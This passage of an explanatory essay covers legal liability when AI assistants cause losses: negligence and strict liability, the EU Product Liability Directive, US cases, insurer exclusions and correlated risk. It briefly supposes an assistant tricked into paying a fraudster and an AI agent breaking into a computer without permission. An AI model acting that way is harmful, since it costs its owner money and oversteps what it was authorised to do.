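| The bank | It sent the money to a stranger | The owner had authorised the assistant to pay bills |

Under *fault-based liability*, the owner has to show that a company was careless and that this caused the loss. Following common practice is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a court found that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one.

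American courts sometimes express this idea as a formula, in which a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose one customer in 1,000 would lose €480 to a forged invoice each year, an expected loss of €0.48 per customer. If checking account numbers costs €0.20 per customer, the maker was careless to omit the check. If it costs €1, omitting it was reasonable, and the victim gets nothing from the maker.

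Under *strict liability*, the maker pays for harm caused by a defective product even if the maker was careful. If strict liability covered this loss, the maker would refund the €480 and could add €0.48 to each customer's yearly price. The €1 check would still cost the maker more than it saved, so strict liability doesn't always make the product safer. It does spread the loss, and the owner no longer has to work out which precautions the maker could have taken.

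EU banks generally have to refund unauthorised payments, but a bank can argue that the owner authorised the payment by giving the assistant permission to pay bills. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number before a transfer, and a bank that skips this check may have to refund the money. If the bank warns of a mismatch and the assistant pays anyway, the owner will probably have to seek compensation from the assistant's maker. In Britain, where refunds depend less on fault, banks have to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost. It is less clear whether this protects someone whose assistant was tricked.

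### What EU and American law cover

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It imposes strict liability and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by an update or for failing to supply security updates. The developer of a model built into an AI assistant can also be liable, as the maker of a component. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If a case's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove, a court can presume a defect or its causal link to the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

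The owner could not recover the €480 under the directive, however, because it excludes purely financial losses. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. An owner whose assistant deletes irreplaceable family photographs might therefore have a claim under the directive, but one whose assistant pays a fraudster has to rely on consumer, contract or negligence law.

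Another EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of those other claims. It was based on fault, but would have let courts presume in certain cases that a company's carelessness had led to the AI system's output. The Commission dropped it in 2025 after governments and lawmakers failed to agree, so the rules of proof in such cases still differ between countries.

In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law and court decisions. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue claims against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for some of those claims. The parties later settled, so the case produced no final judgment. Most states don't allow product-liability claims for purely financial losses, so an owner who lost only money would be left with contract, negligence or consumer-protection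 claims. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary guidance, such as NIST's risk framework, can still influence these cases because courts may use it to judge what a reasonable company would have done.

The law also has a gap when an AI agent breaks into a computer. The main federal hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Fischer and Presta note that when an AI system acts by itself, no one is clearly responsible. The victim could still sue the developer for carelessness, but would have to show what the developer should have done differently.

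### Why insurers exclude AI

Companies can normally buy insurance against liability for harm. But Verisk, whose standard contracts many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional policies. A maker could therefore have liability insurance that doesn't cover its assistant's mistakes.

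Correlated failures help to explain this caution. Suppose an insurer covers a million assistants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing €480. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 1,000 claims a year, almost always between 900 and 1,100, and set aside roughly €480,000 to cover them. If all the assistants share one weakness that an attacker exploits on average once in 1,000 years, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer must pay the whole €480 million at once.

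Insurers can limit this danger by capping their total payments or spreading their coverage across products built on different models. Some already sell policies for AI. Munich Re, for example, covers companies whose models perform worse than promised. Such an insurer has good reason to demand test results before it sets a price, but a new product has no long record of claims, so the price will still be partly a guess.

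### Whether liability makes AI safer

The case for holding the maker liable is that, unlike the owner, it can change the product. If wrong payments cost the maker money, it has a reason to prevent them before any regulator writes a rule. This works only if victims can prove what happened. The EU's disclosure rules help, but a court can't order a company to hand over logs that it never kept. Legally requiring companies to keep logs would cost little compared with the disputes it would settle, although logs of private emails need strong protection.

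Liability can also discourage useful products. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo studied a wave of US lawsuits over jaw implants around 1990. Victims sued large companies that had supplied only the raw materials, and several suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. New patents for medical implants then fell by about a third relative to other medical devices. A wealthy model developer might likewise refuse to supply a small company that makes payment assistants if courts could make the developer pay for all of that company's mistakes. This is a reason to divide liability according to what each company can control, though a weak argument for exempting all of them.

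Losses can also be too small or too large for liability to work well. Few people will hire a lawyer over €480, so a maker could cost 10,000 customers a total of €4.8 million and hardly ever face a lawsuit. To cover such losses, the maker could promise to refund any payment to an account the customer had never approved, without asking the customer to prove who was at fault. A catastrophe, however, could cost more than the company owns, and the threat of further damages does little to deter a company that is already bankrupt. A 1957 law partly addresses this problem for the American nuclear industry. Kierans and colleagues explain that it limits the industry's liability to the insurance available so that victims can get money quickly, but the limit doesn't reduce the harm an accident can do.
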